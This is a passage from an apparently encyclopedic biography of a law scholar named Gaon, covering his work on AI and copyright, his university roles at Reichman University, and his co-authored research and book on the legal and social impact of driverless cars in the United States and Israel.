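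The European Union came closer to Gaon's distinction between kinds of use. Its 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access, and lets everyone else do so unless the owner has reserved the right. Owners can therefore refuse commercial training or charge for it, whereas Gaon's exception would allow the training and require payment. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. One of them, Vince Chhabria, warned that training would often be unlawful if the output flooded the market for the original works. Gaon had made much the same point about cheap substitutes six years earlier.

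### Conferences and a book for lawyers

Gaon also helped organise IP Osgoode's Bracing for Impact conferences, which began in 2018 and dealt with the challenges AI posed for law and public policy. In the thesis, Gaon thanks Michelle Li of IP Osgoode for helping to make the centre's conferences and events happen.

He then edited a collection, *Leading Legal Disruption*, with D'Agostino and Carole Piovesan, a Toronto lawyer who specialises in technology and data. His university pages date it both 2020 and 2021. Its subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and a Toolkit for Lawyers and the Law*, suggests it was meant to be more practical than the thesis, since lawyers had to advise clients about AI while governments were still deciding the rules.

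## Driverless cars, university office and public advice in Israel, 2019 to 2026

Gaon took on management jobs at the Radzyner Law School while he was still a postdoctoral fellow in Toronto. According to Reichman University, from 2019 to 2021 he directed the school's experiential programmes, in which students learn through practical work, and was academic director of its honours programme. He was then the school's executive director, in 2022 according to his English profile and in the academic year 2021–22 according to the university's Hebrew profile. The Hebrew profile also lists him as head of the specialisation in international business law.

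He later became University Secretary, the post responsible for corporate governance. He assists a 17-member board of directors chaired by Uriel Reichman, the university's founding president. Reichman University lists the Secretary among its executives, alongside the president, the provost and the deans, including Zemer, who now heads the law school. Neither of Gaon's profiles gives the year he became Secretary, but he held the office by March 2025, when a Washington University in St. Louis page mentioned it.

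Gaon was a lecturer in 2020 and a senior lecturer in 2024, when Reichman University's law review published one of his articles. By August 2026 he was an associate professor, but the profiles do not give the date of that promotion.

In 2022 Gaon, Zemer and Dov Greenbaum published an edited book in Hebrew on the challenges that emerging technologies pose for Israeli law. Greenbaum had spoken about 3D printing at the 2014 conference. Gaon's chapter is about the future of intellectual property. His longest project of these years was mostly unrelated to copyright.

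### The costs of human driving

Gaon wrote about driverless cars with Guy Seidman, a law professor at the same school. *A Future without Human Driving* (Seidman and Gaon, 2020) argues that people should drive less, at least in crowded cities, once autonomous vehicles offer a practical alternative. The two call themselves neither technophiles nor Luddites, and they admit that they generally dislike driving in cities. In August 2024 they published a Hebrew version in Reichman University's law review, with a long new part on Israel. A book, *The Social and Legal Impact of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), followed, which the university announced on 4 February 2025 (Reichman University, *A new book*, 2025).

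The main harm Seidman and Gaon count is loss of life. Road crashes kill more than 40,000 people a year in the United States, about 110 a day, which they compare to a mid-sized airliner crashing every day. They put the cost of crashes to American society at more than $413 billion in 2018. Worldwide, crashes kill 1.35 million people a year and are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29. In Israel, crashes have killed more than 32,000 people since the state was founded, more than all its wars have, including 364 in 2021.

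Seidman and Gaon also cite a US government estimate that human factors play a part in 94% of serious crashes. Driverless cars would not necessarily prevent all of these, because a driver's mistake may be only the last in a chain of causes that includes a badly designed junction, and computers make mistakes too. The Hebrew article keeps the figure but refers readers to a critic, David Zipper, who called it a "deadly myth" that human error causes most crashes. The 2020 article's claim that computers already drive better than people relies on a piece in *Time* magazine, which was thin support. Better evidence has since come from the American company Waymo, whose driverless taxis have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

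Discomfort is the weakest item on their list. They cite a Gallup poll in which only 34% of American drivers said they enjoyed driving a great deal, but another 44% said they enjoyed it a moderate amount, so most drivers do not seem to need relief from driving. The argument works better for the rush-hour commute, which few people would miss.

Cars are also wasteful. A typical car stands idle about 92% of the time, and the average American owner pays $12,544 a year for roughly 14 hours of use a week. Seattle has 1.6 million parking spaces, more than five per household, and replacing them would cost about $118,000 per household. The Bank of Israel estimated in 2018 that the time Israelis lose in traffic was worth about 35 billion shekels a year, or 2.7% of the country's output.

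Much of this waste comes from private ownership and would remain even if cars drove themselves. A driverless car that is parked outside its owner's office all day takes up as much space as any other car. Seidman and Gaon suggest that it could drive home instead and serve the rest of the family until the evening. That would free the parking space but put an empty car on the road twice a day.

### Why cities come first

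Seidman and Gaon would start with dense cities, where cars do the most harm and people have the best alternatives. Commuters almost double Manhattan's population on a working day, from 1.6 million to 3.1 million. More than half a million people enter Tel Aviv daily, more than live there. Cities benefit from these visitors' work and spending but have little room for their cars. City residents may also give up driving more readily, and only 23% of Manhattan households own a car.

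Rural roads are emptier, so human drivers would hold up driverless cars less there. Driverless services will probably also take longer to reach rural areas. Seidman and Gaon compare their spread to that of electricity, which in 1930 reached 90% of urban areas in the United States but only 10% of rural ones.

They expect governments to discourage people from owning and driving cars, until driving becomes a hobby like horse riding, but they do not expect a complete ban on human driving in the near future. The shift away from horses was also slow. The United States had 21.5 million horses in 1900, the number rose until about 1915, and almost 14 million were left in 1940.

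The 2020 article also claims that human driving is already in decline. The share of American 16-year-olds with a driving licence fell from 46% in 1983 to under 25% in 2014. Seidman and Gaon acknowledge in the Hebrew article that Israel does not fit this pattern. The number of licence holders there rose by 4% in 2022, and by 16% among people aged 16 to 18. Seidman and Gaon attribute this to a lack of alternatives to driving. Israel has invested about €1,400 per resident in public transport infrastructure, against an average of about €10,000 abroad, and most services stop for the Sabbath. This could equally justify building more railways and running more buses, which do not depend on new technology.

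Driverless cars also may not make city traffic much faster. The Hebrew article includes projections for the Boston area if every vehicle were driverless. Parking would take up 48% less space and each lane could carry about 25% more traffic, but vehicles would travel 16% further in total and journey times would fall by only about 4%. Seidman and Gaon accept that driverless cars could add to congestion, because an easier journey encourages people to travel alone, but reply that passengers could at least use the time to work. This is a smaller benefit than the "best of all worlds" they had hoped for in 2020.

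Charging people to drive on crowded roads could reduce traffic sooner, with the cars they already have. Seidman and Gaon worry that such charges are hard on commuters who have no good alternative. The charges are also hard to introduce. Israel passed a law to charge drivers in the Tel Aviv area, but the transport ministry froze the plan in March 2023. New York approved a charge for Manhattan before the 2020 article appeared but only started collecting it in January 2025.

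### Reserved lanes and new rules

Seidman and Gaon write that people and computers driving on the same road have to follow the same traffic code, which allows for human limits such as slow reactions and tiredness. Driverless cars could communicate electronically and react to one another almost at once, but they cannot do this with a human driver in the next lane. Seidman and Gaon conclude that driverless cars will need "a monopoly over lanes" to provide a faster, cheaper commute. Since crowded cities have no room for extra lanes, this means taking lanes or whole streets away from human drivers.

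If a city reserves one of the two lanes on each side of an avenue for driverless cars, that lane will be nearly empty while few people use them, and the other will be more crowded than before. The city would have to persuade drivers to accept worse traffic now for a benefit that may come years later.

James Wilson, a legal author, raised another problem when he reviewed the book in Law Gazette's *The Social and Legal Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*. He gave it three stars out of five and called it thought-provoking, but objected that reserving lanes depends on most roads having more than one. On a single-lane street, a city can only let everyone in or shut human drivers out. In 2020, Seidman and Gaon had mentioned closing whole roads to human drivers, which would answer the objection but is much harsher than reserving a lane. Wilson also thought the rules would have to vary by region and neighbouring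 countries would need to cooperate.

Driverless taxis have so far spread without lanes of their own. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by 2025 it was also carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, on ordinary streets shared with human drivers. Seidman and Gaon had accepted that sharing roads might be possible, but objected that it would slow the driverless cars down. Still, Waymo's experience weakens the case for reserving lanes in advance, since cities can wait to see how much time a reserved lane would save.

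Seidman and Gaon think that limits on human driving would survive a legal challenge. Cities already close streets to cars and reserve lanes for buses. American law treats a driving licence as a privilege, and Israeli law lets the state restrict freedom of movement under certain conditions. People who cannot drive themselves can still travel, but only where driverless rides are available and affordable.

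Seidman and Gaon argue that regulators should keep driverless cars off public roads until they have proved safe, decide who may use which roads and when, and make sure that cars from different manufacturers can communicate. Gaon's background in competition law is relevant to the last task. Rival companies that agree on technical standards may break antitrust law, so Seidman and Gaon want the government to set the standards or require the companies to agree on them. The Hebrew article also returns to Shneiderman's algorithm safety board, on which Gaon and Stedman had based their proposed Canadian agency.

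### Israel's first rules for driverless cars

Israel adopted a national programme for smart transport in January 2017. It is home to Mobileye, a large developer of driver-assistance technology, but by 2021 only five companies had tested driverless cars there, compared with 54 in California.

In 2022 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, amended the Traffic Ordinance to allow trial services with driverless cars. The government's bill covered public uses such as passenger transport and deliveries, but not private ones. An operator had to be a company registered in Israel, with a control centre that supported its cars continuously. The licensing authority would test the vehicles separately. The bill limited the trials to 400 vehicles because their effect on congestion was unknown, but the Knesset raised the limit to 500.

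Israel therefore began by adding a few driverless cars to roads full of human drivers, without first clearing lanes for them. This could show whether the cars are safe, but not much about congestion in a country that had about 2.9 million private vehicles in 2017. The limit is also modest compared with a forecast that Seidman and Gaon cite. In 2016, the transport ministry's chief scientist predicted that people would not be allowed to drive on Israel's roads by 2040.

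Legal personhood, a main subject of Gaon's thesis, also bears on liability for driverless cars. If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist, the cyclist cannot sue the taxi, because it is not a legal person. The passenger was not driving. The engineers may be able to argue that they could not have foreseen what the car would do, so an ordinary negligence claim might fail. Making the taxi a legal person would not help the cyclist by itself, since someone would still have to provide the money. Israel's Justice Ministry asked the public for views on liability and insurance in February 2021.

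Seidman and Gaon also worry about cyberattacks. A hacker could take over one car and drive it into a crowd, or stop many cars at once and block main roads. They consider the danger real in Israel, where attackers have repeatedly used vehicles as weapons. They are less concerned about the "trolley problem", the question of whether a car should hit a pedestrian or swerve into a tree. They suggest that engineers might avoid it by protecting passengers so well that the car can always swerve into the tree.

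### What people would lose

Seidman and Gaon argue that people would have even less contact with one another if they gave up driving, at a time when loneliness is already increasing. They reason that almost all adults who drive, including senior officials and company executives, have to follow the same rules and make allowances for strangers. The last and longest of the book's 14 chapters is "The social isolation conundrum".

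The end of driving may not be much of a loss in this respect. Drivers mostly see one another through car windows, and Seidman and Gaon note that anonymity makes some of them behave worse. A driverless minibus would bring strangers closer together than separate cars do. But Seidman and Gaon also claim that driverless cars offer privacy, so the cars most likely to attract drivers may be the ones that isolate them most.

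The book also has several chapters on traffic law, including one on what might replace it. One part discusses whether the law on using vehicles should be an academic discipline. Law Gazette's reviewer found that discussion "rather arcane" and doubted that many people outside law schools would care.

### Advice on AI in schools

In 2025 Gaon joined an Israeli advisory council on bringing AI into schools and improving education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, according to his Reichman University profile. His Hebrew profile calls it a national council. Neither profile lists the other members, explains the council's powers or describes Gaon's role as legal work.

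The Education Ministry was introducing a large reform in the same field that year. Ynet News' *September 1* put the investment at half a billion shekels. The plan included two more hours of science and mathematics a week for seventh graders, 380 high-tech groups in middle and high schools, and improvements to 180 elementary schools. The slides in the ministry's *STEM כחלק ממהלך ישראל ריאלית* (2025) also set a target for 60% of pupils and teaching staff to become competent in using AI. It is unclear whether the council had any part in the reform.
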